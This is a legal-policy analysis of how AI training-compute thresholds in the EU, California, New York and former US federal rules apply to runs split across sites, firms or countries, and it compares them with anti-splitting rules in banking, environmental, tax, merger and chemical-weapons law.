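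If a developer combined ten finished models into a mixture of experts, the guidelines' rule on combined weights would apply, and the developer would have to add up the compute used to make all ten. The developer probably wouldn't have to do this if it kept the models separate and only passed each question from one to another, because there would be no combined weights.

In reinforcement learning, distant sites produce attempts at problems, which then serve as training data. This looks like synthetic data generation, so the compute used to produce the attempts counts as long as they stay private. In INTELLECT-2, producing the attempts took four times as much compute as the updates. If a developer published all the attempts from a run like that, a literal reading of the exclusion for public synthetic data would let it leave out 80% of the compute for that stage. The Commission justifies the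 exclusion on the grounds that public synthetic text may be indistinguishable from other public text. That reason hardly applies to a developer that generated the text itself, and recital 111 lists synthetic data generation without any exception for published data.

It is also unclear whether to count work that a coordinator rejects, such as the updates that the validator discarded in Covenant-72B. There is a good argument for leaving those updates out, since they never changed the parameters. But the Commission counts rejected text because the developer needed it to select the best, and the same could be said of rejected updates. Rejected work may have added roughly 40% to the operations in Covenant-72B, and the same percentage would take a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP past 10^25.

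Safety tests, calculations repeated to save memory, and experiments that only teach the developer something don't count either. These exclusions apply equally to split and ordinary runs.

### Who is responsible for a joint run in the EU?

The act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider alone. A developer that rents chips from four cloud companies must add up the compute used in the four jobs. These provisions don't require the cloud companies to find out whether their customers' jobs are part of the same training run.

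The definition of a provider also covers an organisation that has a model developed for it and puts it on the market under its own name. According to a European Commission FAQ for companies, what matters is under whose authority the training takes place, which depends on the circumstances, including the contracts between those involved. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by hiring a different contractor to run each site.

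For a consortium, the guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider, though in some cases it may be the consortium itself. In the earlier example, twenty universities contribute 10^24 FLOP each, for a total of 2 × 10^25. The coordinator would normally have to notify the Commission, even though each university used only a tenth of the threshold amount. The act does not apply to models made and used solely for scientific research, and these duties apply only once a model reaches the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, which can include releasing it free of charge.

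Most of the public runs described earlier have an obvious candidate for provider. Covenant AI, for example, directed the training of Covenant-72B and published the result. If the company supplies the model commercially in the EU, it is probably the provider and has the lighter duties that apply between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. The dozens of participants who supplied the chips are probably not providers, since they neither directed the training nor released the model.

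A project without a coordinator would be harder to regulate. The definition of a provider includes any "other body", which might cover a loose group of volunteers, but such a group may have no address, no bank account and nobody who knows the total compute. This problem is hypothetical so far. Even in its open run, Pluralis used its own program to admit participants.

### A model that passes from one firm to another

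Suppose firm A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it. Firm B, unrelated to A, trains it further with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and sells the result. Training the model has now taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total. Does anyone have to notify the Commission?

1. A's own model is below 10^25, so A had nothing to notify when it released it.
2. B started from A's weights. Under the rule on existing weights, the compute behind them counts towards the new model, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The presumption in Article 51(2) therefore appears to apply to the new model.
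3. The duty to notify falls on the provider. Under the guidelines, a firm that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the result only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.
4. As an indication of such a change, the Commission looks at whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. A third of 9 × 10^24 is 3 × 10^24, and B used only 2 × 10^24.
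5. A separate rule applies if the original model already has systemic risk. A firm that becomes the provider of a modified version then takes on the full duties. A's model was below the threshold, so this rule doesn't help.

The new model is therefore above the threshold, but nobody qualifies as a new provider under the usual test. The result changes if A and B are connected, if B adds more compute, or even if B knows less about A's model.

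| Second stage, after 9 × 10^24 FLOP | Provider of the result | Duty to notify |
|---|---|---|
| A itself adds 2 × 10^24 | A | Yes, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 |
| B adds 2 × 10^24 on A's behalf | A | Yes, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 |
| B adds 2 × 10^24 independently | Unclear | Unclear |
| B adds 4 × 10^24 independently | B | Yes, the total is 1.3 × 10^25 |
| B adds 2 × 10^24 independently and cannot find out or estimate how much A used | B | Unclear, because B does not know the total |

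The first two rows follow from the Commission's broad idea of a model. Everything a provider does after the main training run, or has others do on its behalf, belongs to the same model, so a company can't restart the count by giving a new version a new name.

The last row uses a substitute test, which applies when B can't know or estimate the compute behind the original model. The Commission then replaces the usual limit with a third of a fixed threshold. For a model without systemic risk, the threshold is 10^23 FLOP, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and B's addition is 60 times as large. So B becomes a provider if A keeps its figures secret, but not if A publishes them. B could often make an estimate, since anyone can count the parameters of a model whose weights are public, though the number of training tokens is harder to find out.

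B arguably should notify the Commission even in the unclear case. The one-third limit is only an indication, and crossing the threshold could itself be a significant change in systemic risk. The act also defines a provider as anyone who develops a general-purpose model and markets it under their own name, and the guidelines can't override that definition. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they use more than a third of the original compute. A firm that stayed below a third could reasonably rely on that statement.

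*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, considers who is responsible for smaller modifications in general. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider stays responsible unless the other firm markets the modified model under its own name or trademark. On this reading, B would be responsible in the example if it sold the model under its own brand, and otherwise A would be. Holding A responsible would be strange, because A might not know that B had done anything. Orrick points out that the act gives the original provider no right to information from firms that modify its model, and recommends that providers put reporting duties and audit rights into their licences. That is difficult for a provider that releases its weights to everyone, because it can lose the act's exemptions for open-source models if its terms are restrictive.

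If nobody notifies the Commission, it can still designate the model based on its capabilities and impact, but it would first have to notice the model, and it would still have to decide who the provider is.

#### How large is the gap?

For a single modification, the gap is narrow. If the original model took C FLOP and the second firm adds at most C/3, the total can pass 10^25 only if

C + C/3 > 10^25, so C > 7.5 × 10^24.

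The original model's training compute therefore has to be between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the total can't exceed 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP. These amounts are small compared with the compute used to train the leading models of 2026.

Several modifications in a row could go much further. Suppose each firm adds a third of everything that came before, and the Commission treats the model each firm receives as the "original". The total then grows by a factor of 4/3 at each stage. Starting from 9 × 10^24, nine stages bring it to

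9 × 10^24 × (4/3)^9 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26.

No firm would have gone over a third. If "original" always means the first model in the chain, each firm can add only 3 × 10^24, and it would take 31 firms to pass 10^26. The guidelines don't specify which meaning applies or, as Orrick notes, whether several modifications by the same firm are counted together. Orrick advises firms to keep a running total because the act's emphasis on cumulative compute suggests they might be.

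A chain of nine independent firms seems unlikely. If the firms agreed on it in advance, the Commission could treat them as a consortium, or the later firms as acting for the first. A firm that wanted to avoid the threshold would probably find distillation easier.

The definition of training compute could widen the gap. For models below the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. It uses a broader, cumulative count to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. Suppose B spends 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, of which 8 × 10^24 goes into producing attempts and 2 × 10^24 into updating the model. On the narrow count, B has used only 2 × 10^24, less than a third of A's compute. On the broad count, the model has reached 1.9 × 10^25. It is unclear which count applies to B's modification, because that depends on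 whether the resulting model has systemic risk, which is part of what B needs to find out.

According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, an earlier draft set the limit for modifications at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, whatever the size of the original model. B's 2 × 10^24 FLOP would have been more than 600 times that limit. The final version spares the many firms that fine-tune large models with little compute, but it also creates the gap described here.

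The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines since. In May 2026, its publication page still dated them 18 July 2025, and its FAQ still included the one-third test that spring. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two dates in 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models, but the content it describes matches the 2025 text. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 mainly postpone the rules for high-risk systems, and none of the changes Mayer Brown lists affects the 10^25 threshold. The Commission expects to review its approach to modifications as firms use more compute for them. Until then, a firm in B's position could consult the Commission's AI Office. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office prefers technical discussions with companies to immediate penalties.

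### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Frontier developers must publish information about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

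These definitions, in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code, contain no condition about data centres or connections. The natural reading is that a company training one model at four sites, with 3 × 10^25 operations at each, has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier developer. This is again an inference, but a fairly safe one, because all the operations go into training the same model. The definitions also count integer operations, so a developer can't reduce its total by using a different number format.

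California's law has no equivalent of the EU's annex, and its definition does not settle whether training includes the operations used to generate synthetic text or to train a model that is later distilled. The definition refers to "the original training run" in the singular, which fits a DiLoCo run but is hard to apply to a model made by merging two finished models. A court might count both earlier runs, one of them, or neither.

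The larger difficulty is the definition of a frontier developer, which is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use," enough computing power to reach the threshold. The first condition concerns the model and the second concerns the person, so when several developers are involved, one of them can meet one condition but not the other.

If the same sequence of firms used ten times the compute, firm A would train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and firm B would continue with 2 × 10^25. The count for the model includes the original training run, so the result appears to be a frontier model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations. But on a plain reading neither firm is a frontier developer, because A used only 9 × 10^25 operations and B only 2 × 10^25. Arguing that B "used" A's computing power by building on its model would fit the definition of a frontier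 model, which adds the two stages together. But it would stretch the ordinary meaning of "used", and a firm facing a penalty would contest it.

The gap in the EU's rules closes once B adds more than a third of A's compute. California's remains as long as each firm uses less than 10^26 operations, even if B does more training than A. For example, two firms could each use 9 × 10^25 operations on the same model, for a total of 1.8 × 10^26.

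For pooled training runs, SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's guidance that a consortium's coordinator is usually responsible. If four companies contribute 4 × 10^25 operations each and set up a joint company to direct the training, that company has arguably used all 1.6 × 10^26 and is a frontier developer. The same should hold if one of the four directs the run and rents the others' chips. If the four only coordinate informally, each can argue that it used only its own share.

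To decide whether a frontier developer is a large one, California's act adds its revenue to that of its affiliates, meaning companies under common control. The act has no similar wording for computing power. A group of companies that divided a run among three subsidiaries could therefore argue that none of them reached 10^26. That argument would be weak if the parent company directed the work, because the parent would have initiated the training and used its subsidiaries' chips to carry it out. Still, the legislature could have removed the doubt by using the same phrase for computing power that it used for revenue.

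From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, but the updates take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, used a different test. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. To be a large developer, a company also had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. If four companies had each spent $30 million on a joint run, the model would have been above the cost limit, but none of them would have been a large developer on that spending alone. The same version also covered models made by distilling a frontier model, if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. This directly addressed the teacher-and-student problem, which the EU handles only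 through designation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments in early 2026 brought its main definitions close to California's. Where the two laws use the same words, New York's should also count one developer's sites together, but firms that share a model may still each stay below 10^26 operations.

The same two questions apply to Illinois' SB 315 and any similar state measure. Does the threshold apply to the model or to the compute each person used? And does a firm that continues training another firm's model take over the earlier total?

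### The former federal tests

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, told the Department of Commerce to collect reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, wherever the training took place. It also covered computing clusters, but only if the machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", had connections of more than 100 Gbit/s and could together perform 10^20 operations per second. That is roughly 100,000 H100s, at about 10^15 operations per second each.

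A company might have four distant data centres, each containing 60,000 H100s. No site would reach 10^20 operations per second, so the order would not have required the company to report a cluster. If it used all four sites to train one model for 90 days at 40% utilisation, it would perform about 7.5 × 10^26 operations. That is more than seven times the threshold for models, so the company would have had to report the model even though it had no cluster to report.

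A third provision, covering foreign customers who rent computing power from American cloud companies, combined the tests. It applied to a model only if the customer used more than 10^26 operations and trained it on a cluster that met the single-data-centre condition. A foreign customer who split a run between smaller data centres would have fallen outside the provision, however large the total. Harned concludes that the order's 10^26 threshold depended on such a cluster, which is correct for this provision but not for the general duty to report models. Harned also notes that California's vetoed 2024 bill used the same speeds for clusters but did not require them to be in a single data centre.

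The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security made a similar change in the detailed reporting rules it proposed in September 2024. American companies would have had to report every quarter if they carried out, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. They would also have had to report clusters of more than 10^20 operations per second. For clusters, the Bureau dropped the single-data-centre condition and raised the connection speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s. It had not made the rule final when President Trump revoked the order behind it.

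The proposal applied its threshold to each training run rather than each model, so it was less able to catch a model trained in stages. If firm A used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and firm B later added 2 × 10^25, these could have counted as two runs, each too small to report. Within a single run, the location of the chips would not have mattered.

The proposal's new definition of a cluster would have covered some distant sites, if long-distance cables count as "data center networking". Machines only had to be connected "transitively", so if site 1 had a fast link to site 2, and site 2 had one to site 3, all three would belong to the same cluster. Campuses that exchange full gradients over very fast fibre could therefore have formed one cluster. Sites that use Streaming DiLoCo need only a few Gbit/s between them, far below the 300 Gbit/s threshold, so each could have remained a separate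 cluster even while they trained a single model.

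## How have other laws treated activity divided to stay under a threshold?

None of the AI laws above has an express rule for a run divided among several sites or firms. Lawmakers have met the same problem elsewhere, because when a duty begins at a fixed amount, some people stay just below it. Most of the older laws discussed here add the parts together, but they differ on whose parts count, over what period, and whether the reason for dividing them matters.

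### Cash deposits in the United States

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. A customer with $18,000 could once avoid a report by making two deposits of $9,000, so in 1987 the Treasury told banks to add related transactions together. The current rule, *Aggregation* (eCFR, 31 CFR 1010.313), requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in either cash paid in or cash paid out during one business day. The bank must include transactions at all its domestic branches.

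This rule applies whatever the customer's motive, but it depends on what the bank knows. Transactions by separate companies can also be counted together. FinCEN, the Treasury office that collects the reports, has considered a case in which one person owned three companies with their own tax numbers and accounts, but regularly used money from one to pay the expenses of the others.

The daily total still misses deposits of $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, or two deposits at different banks on the same day. Congress therefore made it a crime to structure transactions, which means dividing them to avoid a report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (31 USC 5324) requires "the purpose of evading" the reporting rules and sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations'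 *Structure (structuring)* covers transactions of any amount, including those spread across several banks or days, even if they never exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day.

The law adds up amounts over a short period automatically, but over a longer period only with proof of intent. The rule for people who carry cash into or out of the United States works the same way. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) adds together everything a person carries on one calendar day, and includes amounts carried on other days only if the person spread them out to evade the reporting requirement.

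Proving intent has been difficult. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994), Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino $160,000 from playing blackjack. He arrived with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report it, so he used the cash to buy cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each from different banks. He admitted that he wanted to avoid the reports. The Court nevertheless reversed his conviction by five votes to four, because the law at the time punished only "willful" violations and the prosecution had not had to prove he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed the willfulness requirement within months. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the report.

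Justice Ginsburg, who wrote the majority opinion, had pointed out that people divide cash for harmless reasons too. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week because she fears a tax audit, and someone else might do it for fear of burglars. Later enforcement gave her worry some support. The Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA) reported in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) that the IRS, the tax authority, had used the structuring law mainly against people whose money was legal. They made up 91% of the 278 sampled investigations in which the source could be established, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. The IRS had already restricted seizures of legal money in structuring cases in October 2014, and Congress wrote the restriction into law in 2019.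 Structuring cases fell from over 25% of seizures in 2012 to 0.5% in 2019, according to *Beyond Taxes* by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against such seizures.

The automatic rule has a different weakness, which is the number of reports it produces. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by Congress's auditors at GAO, counted about 167 million reports in ten years. Investigators opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's database. The threshold has stayed at $10,000 since 1972, when prices were about a seventh of their 2023 level. Some banks also told the auditors that they found the rules on adding transactions together unclear. The IRS defends the system by citing a 98% conviction rate in its cases that used bank filings from 2023 to 2025. Those filings also include reports of suspicious transactions, so the rate is weak evidence for the value of the cash reports alone.

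A training run differs from a series of deposits in several ways. A bank handles the money and knows the amount, whereas a cloud company usually knows only about its own customer's job. A run also lasts months, so a daily total would be useless. Excessive reporting is less of a danger, because there are dozens of very large runs rather than millions. Harmless reasons for splitting would be a bigger problem than they are with cash, because developers split runs mainly to get enough electricity, and a prosecutor would have to show that a particular developer had another motive.

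### Forests and bogs in Ireland

The EU's directive on environmental impact assessment requires a study of a large project's effects before an authority permits it. Each country sets its own threshold for many types of project. Ireland required a study for new forests of more than 70 hectares planted over three years, other land conversions of more than 100 hectares, and peat extraction of more than 50 hectares. The European Commission took Ireland to the Court of Justice of the European Union and won in 1999 (*Commission v Ireland*, C-392/96). InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, reproduces the judgment.

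The Commission complained that several developers could each plant just under 70 hectares of neighbouring land and cover a whole area without a study. In the Burren, a region of bare limestone with rare plants and ancient remains, a survey had found 59 newly cleared sites. They averaged little more than 4 hectares each but totalled 256 hectares, and nobody had assessed any of them. Peat extraction at Clonfinane bog began below the threshold in 1994. It already covered more than 50 hectares by 1996, when somebody asked whether it needed a study. An open training run could grow past a threshold in the same way.

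Ireland objected that the Commission had not proved that anyone had abused the thresholds. The Court replied that the Commission did not have to, because the fault was in the wording of the Irish law and a directive meant to prevent damage should be enforceable before damage occurs. A country that sets a threshold by size must also ensure that developers cannot get around the directive by splitting projects. The Court also rejected size as the only criterion, since a small project can do great harm in a sensitive place. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice rules on criteria that determine requirement to assess* reports that the Court took the same view of building projects in cities in 2023.

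The judgment places the duty on the legislature and requires neither common ownership nor an intention to evade. It gives no formula, so a country still has to decide how close two forests must be, and how many years may separate them, for them to count together.

Part of this reasoning does not carry over to AI. Ten unrelated companies that each train a model with 10^24 FLOP do not create a 10^25 FLOP model, whereas ten that each drain a tenth of a bog do destroy the bog. The case supports adding together the parts of one run, but is a poor argument for adding up separate runs that happen at the same time.

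### The power line between Italy and Austria

Ten years later the Court had to decide how to treat a project that crossed a border. Alpe Adria Energia, an Italian company, wanted to link the Italian and Austrian electricity grids with a 220-kilovolt overhead line. About 41 km of the line would be in Italy, and the remaining 7.4 km would run from the border to a new substation at Weidenburg, in the Austrian province of Carinthia.

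The directive itself makes a study compulsory for overhead lines of at least 220 kilovolts and more than 15 km. In July 2007 Alpe Adria asked the Carinthian government whether it needed one. The government decided in October that it did not, because the Austrian part was shorter than 15 km. It argued as follows:

1. The directive has an article on projects that affect a neighbouring country, but that article covers only projects located entirely in one country.
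2. The directive has no provision for a project that is itself located in two countries.
3. Each country must therefore apply its own law to its own part.
4. Austrian law had no provision for counting the whole length of a cross-border line.

Carinthia's environment ombudsman, an official who can challenge such decisions, appealed to Austria's environmental tribunal. The tribunal asked the CJEU whether a country must require a study when the sections in both countries together exceed the threshold but its own section is below it. Alpe Adria called the question hypothetical, but the Court agreed to answer it.

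In *Umweltanwalt von Kärnten v Kärntner Landesregierung* (2009, case C-205/08), the CJEU first considered the project as a whole. A 220-kilovolt line of 48.4 km plainly belongs to the type for which a study is compulsory. The Court then considered whether the border changed this. It held that the directive's terms must have the same meaning in every member state, in the light of their context and purpose, so national law could not settle the matter. The directive has a wide scope and covers a project's overall effects, whether or not the project crosses a border.

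The Court then applied its earlier case law against splitting. Developers cannot avoid the directive by dividing a project, and authorities must not ignore the combined effect of several projects. The Court therefore held that cross-border projects were not exempt just because the directive did not mention them. It reasoned that the directive would lose much of its effect if each authority could disregard the part of a project on the other side of the border. The article on affected neighbours, on which Carinthia had relied, instead supported covering these projects, because it showed that countries were expected to cooperate under the directive.

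Carinthia therefore lost. The short Austrian section could not by itself exempt the project from a study, and Austria had to assess the project in its own territory. The Court used the total length to decide whether the duty applied, but left each country responsible for its own part. It did not order a joint study or give either country authority over the other's section. The Austrian Chancellery (Bundeskanzleramt) sent the ruling to all ministries and provincial governments in *Urteil des Gerichtshofs der Europäischen Gemeinschaften vom 10. Dezember 2009* (2010).

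Nobody had to show that Alpe Adria had drawn its route to avoid a study. The company could hardly have hoped to avoid one altogether, because the Italian section was far above the 15 km threshold. But the same reasoning would apply if both sections were below it. A line running for 10 km in each country would still require a study in both, because its total length would be 20 km.

This case is the closest precedent for a training run with sites in several countries. In both, one developer has a single plan, and borders split its total size into parts. But the Court could add the lengths of the two sections only because Italy and Austria were bound by the same directive and answerable to the same court. The next section covers countries that share neither. The facts were also easier to establish than they would be for AI, because the company had told the authorities how long the line was.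 A power line is also visible and does only one thing, whereas a data centre can train one model one month and another the next while looking the same from outside.

### Companies that divide a business

Tax treaties deal with businesses that are split by function. A country can normally tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, such as a branch or factory. A place used only for preparatory or auxiliary work, such as storing goods, does not count. A company could therefore divide a business among several places, each of which looked auxiliary on its own.

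In 2017 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, added an anti-fragmentation rule to its Model Tax Convention, the basis for many tax treaties. Under Article 5(4.1), a place loses its exemption if the same company, or a closely related one, also does business elsewhere in the country and the activities are "complementary functions that are part of a cohesive business operation". The rule also requires that one of the places already be a permanent establishment or that the combined activity be more than auxiliary. Companies are closely related if one controls the other or the same persons control both, and owning more than half is enough.

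In an example from the OECD's commentary, a foreign manufacturer has a local subsidiary that runs a shop. The manufacturer keeps large appliances in its own small warehouse nearby, and the shop's staff fetch them when customers buy them. Storage alone would be exempt, but the warehouse and the shop together sell appliances, so the manufacturer becomes taxable too.

The rule has no time limit and requires no proof of motive. Its practical reach depends on the treaty. A multilateral convention first signed in June 2017 lets countries add the rule to their existing treaties or decline it, and a number have declined. The same convention offers an optional rule for building sites, which become permanent establishments after twelve months under the OECD's model. If a company works on a site for eight months and its subsidiary does connected work there for another six, this second rule adds the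 two periods together, for a total of fourteen months.

The tax rule is nearly useless as a precedent for a run in several countries, since it combines only places in the same country. Its ownership test would also miss a consortium of independent universities. The idea of complementary functions is more helpful, and it describes pipeline parallelism well because each site holds different layers and none can train the model alone. It fits DiLoCo less well, because every site does the same kind of work on a full copy of the model and a lawyer could argue that the sites duplicate one another.

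European merger control uses dates and parties to decide which purchases to count together. Under the main test in the EU's Merger Regulation (139/2004), companies must notify the European Commission of a takeover if their combined worldwide turnover is above €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU, with an exception for mainly national deals. When a company buys only part of another, only that part's turnover counts on the seller's side. Without a further rule, a buyer could avoid notification by taking over a large business in small pieces. Article 5(2) prevents this by treating two or more such purchases between the same parties within two years as a single purchase made on the date of the last one.

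Suppose a group with a turnover of €10 billion buys three divisions from one seller over 18 months, each with €90 million of turnover in the EU. Each division is well below the €250 million threshold, but together they reach €270 million, so the third purchase makes all three notifiable. According to the Commission's 2008 notice on jurisdiction, the rule exists to stop parties from breaking up a sale to avoid review. The Commission does not have to prove that they did so, and the divisions may belong to different industries. This makes the rule easy to apply, but it does not cover a purchase after 25 months. The EU's courts have a separate test for deals that depend on one another. In *Cementbouw* (2006), a case about Dutch building materials, the General Court held that several transactions form one concentration if none would have gone ahead without the others.

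A sale has a date and two named parties, while a training run can last for months with changing participants. The two-year rule would work if firm B trained firm A's model further in several small stages, but not if the model passed from A to B to C, because the parties would be different each time.

### Chemical plants, counted one by one

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, mostly does not add together production at different sites. It requires governments to declare civilian plants that handle chemicals with both peaceful and military uses, so that international inspectors know where to go. For the chemicals in Schedule 3, which industry makes in bulk, a government must declare a plant site if a plant there produced more than 30 tonnes of one of them in the previous calendar year or expects to do so in the next. If a company makes 25 tonnes of one of these chemicals at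 each of four sites, it produces 100 tonnes a year, but its government does not have to declare any of the sites.

The treaty defines a plant site as a local group of plants under one operational control. It sometimes adds together production within a site. For example, organic chemicals that are not on any of its lists have a threshold of 200 tonnes for the whole site. Governments also report national totals for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, but those totals don't determine which sites they must declare. These thresholds also apply regardless of motive. It is hard to know how many owners deliberately keep production below them, since their sites never appear in the declarations.

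The drafters could accept this gap because other parts of the treaty apply however production is divided. Making chemical weapons is illegal in any quantity, so a government cannot make production legal by spreading it over a hundred small plants. For the substances the drafters thought most dangerous, those in Schedule 1, each country may have no more than one tonne in total across all sites for permitted purposes.

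Declaring plant by plant resembles a cluster-based threshold, and both have the advantage that an inspector can visit what the law counts. But there is less reason to judge sites separately when they share a training run than when they make chemicals. Chemical production split across four sites yields four separate batches, each as poisonous per kilogram as a single large one would be. Four sites that train together make one model, which is more capable than any of them could have made alone with a quarter of the compute.

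### Four recurring tests

| Law | What it adds together | Link it requires | Period | Does intent to evade matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cash reporting | Cash paid in, or cash paid out, at one bank | By or on behalf of the same person, to the bank's knowledge | One business day | No |
| US structuring offence | Transactions at any number of banks | The same person or people acting together | No fixed limit | Yes |
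| EU environmental assessment | Parts of a project, and effects of several projects | One project, or a joint effect on the environment | None fixed by the Court | No |
| OECD anti-fragmentation rule | Activities at places in one country | Related companies and complementary functions | None | No |
| EU merger control | Purchases of parts of a business | The same buyer and seller | Two years | No |
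| Chemical Weapons Convention (declarations) | At most, production within one plant site | Location and operational control | Usually a calendar year | No |

Four tests recur in these laws, although no law uses all four. The most common is **common control**. The cash rule requires one person behind several deposits, the tax rule requires an owner with more than half, and the merger rule requires the same corporate groups. In a training run, the obvious equivalent is the coordinator. The test works poorly when unrelated firms train a model one after another. The Irish case shows that a law can group activities without common control, but it then requires another explanation of why strangers' activities belong together.

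**Common purpose** can mean that the parts serve the same end, as when both sections of Alpe Adria's line served to connect two grids. It can also mean that somebody divided the parts to evade the law, which an American prosecutor must prove in a structuring case. For a split run, a shared end is far easier to establish, because the sites' instructions show that they are training one model, while there may be no record of why the developer chose four sites instead of one.

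The test of *functional unity* is whether the parts work as a whole. An Austrian power line that stops at the border carries no electricity to Italy, and in *Cementbouw* no transaction made sense to the parties without the others. The sites in a DiLoCo run meet this test well, even though each could train a model alone, because every exchange changes the parameters at all of them. The test is harder to apply when one developer uses a finished model to generate training text for another model, because the two calculations may be months apart and share no parameters.

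Laws often use **closeness in time** as a substitute for the other links when those would take a lot of work to prove. Any time limit is partly arbitrary, and a limit that suits one activity can be wrong for another. Sites that train simultaneously would fall within even a short limit. But in the earlier example of nine firms that each add a third to a model's compute, the chain would last 27 months if each firm took three months, which is longer than the window in merger law.

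## Is a run spread across several countries one regulated activity?

In the Alpe Adria case, one directive and one court covered both ends of the power line. Many countries have no such directive or court in common, yet a training run could cross their borders as easily as it could cross a single country. Suppose that Northland, Eastland, Southland and Westland each require a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. A company in Northland coordinates a DiLoCo run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, split equally among four data centres, one in each country, so each country hosts 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company owns the data centre in Northland and rents the other three from local firms.

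If the run lasts 120 days, the sites together perform 10^23 FLOP a day and reach the limit at the end of day 100. By then each country has hosted only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Whether anybody needs a licence depends on whether the law treats the run as one activity or four.

### The arguments for one activity and for four

The four sites produce a single set of weights. They also follow a single procedure, because the company chooses the model, the text and the schedule for all of them. Every exchange spreads each site's changes to the others, so after the first round nobody can separate Southland's share of the model from the rest. When training ends, each data centre holds a copy of the finished model. The copy in Southland took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, although Southland's chips did a quarter of that work.

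Another argument for treating the run as one activity is that no part of it is usable alone. This argument applies better to pipeline parallelism than to DiLoCo, where each site could train a model alone. On the curve that Google's researchers fitted for data parallelism, a model trained with a quarter of the compute has a loss about 7% higher, which makes it worse but still usable.

The argument for counting the run as four activities starts with the fact that the machines and owners are separate. The firm in Southland agreed to do 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well within its country's limit. If the law adds the work done elsewhere, whether the firm broke the law depends on events in three other countries that it doesn't control and may not know about. Governments may also object to foreign authorities claiming a say over computing in their territory, since a state's power normally ends at its border.

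The technical facts favour counting the compute together. Separate ownership is a better argument about whom to punish than about what to count. A law could count the whole run and still spare a firm that had no reason to suspect its work was part of a larger run. In the Alpe Adria judgment, the court also treated what to count and who is responsible for it as separate questions.

### What each country may regulate

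International law treats making a law about conduct abroad differently from enforcing it there. The classic judgment on both comes from the Permanent Court of International Justice (1927), the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit the Turkish ship *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and a court sentenced him to 80 days in prison. France argued that Turkey could not prosecute him unless a rule of international law allowed it.

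The judges were evenly divided, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. Three parts of the judgment matter for a split run:

1. A state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it.
2. A state may apply its own laws, in its own courts, to people and acts abroad unless a rule of international law forbids it.
3. Many countries treat an offence as committed at home if one of its constituent elements, especially its effects, occurred there, even if the offender was abroad. The Court found no rule against this. The deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship, which it treated like Turkish territory.

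Suppose Southland makes it an offence to carry out any part of an unlicensed training run that uses more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Some of the computing takes place in Southland, so one element of the offence is local. Southland could prosecute the local firm and, on the reasoning in *Lotus*, the company in Northland that directed the work. Eastland and Westland could do the same, so several countries may regulate the whole run at once.

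The comparison with *Lotus* is imperfect because the harm in that case occurred entirely on the Turkish ship, while Southland hosts an amount of computing that would be lawful by itself. The judgment was also controversial from the start. One of the judges objected, in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, to the idea that international law permits everything it does not prohibit. Many lawyers now say that a state needs a real connection with the conduct it regulates. A data centre that performs a quarter of the run should provide that connection, whichever view is right.

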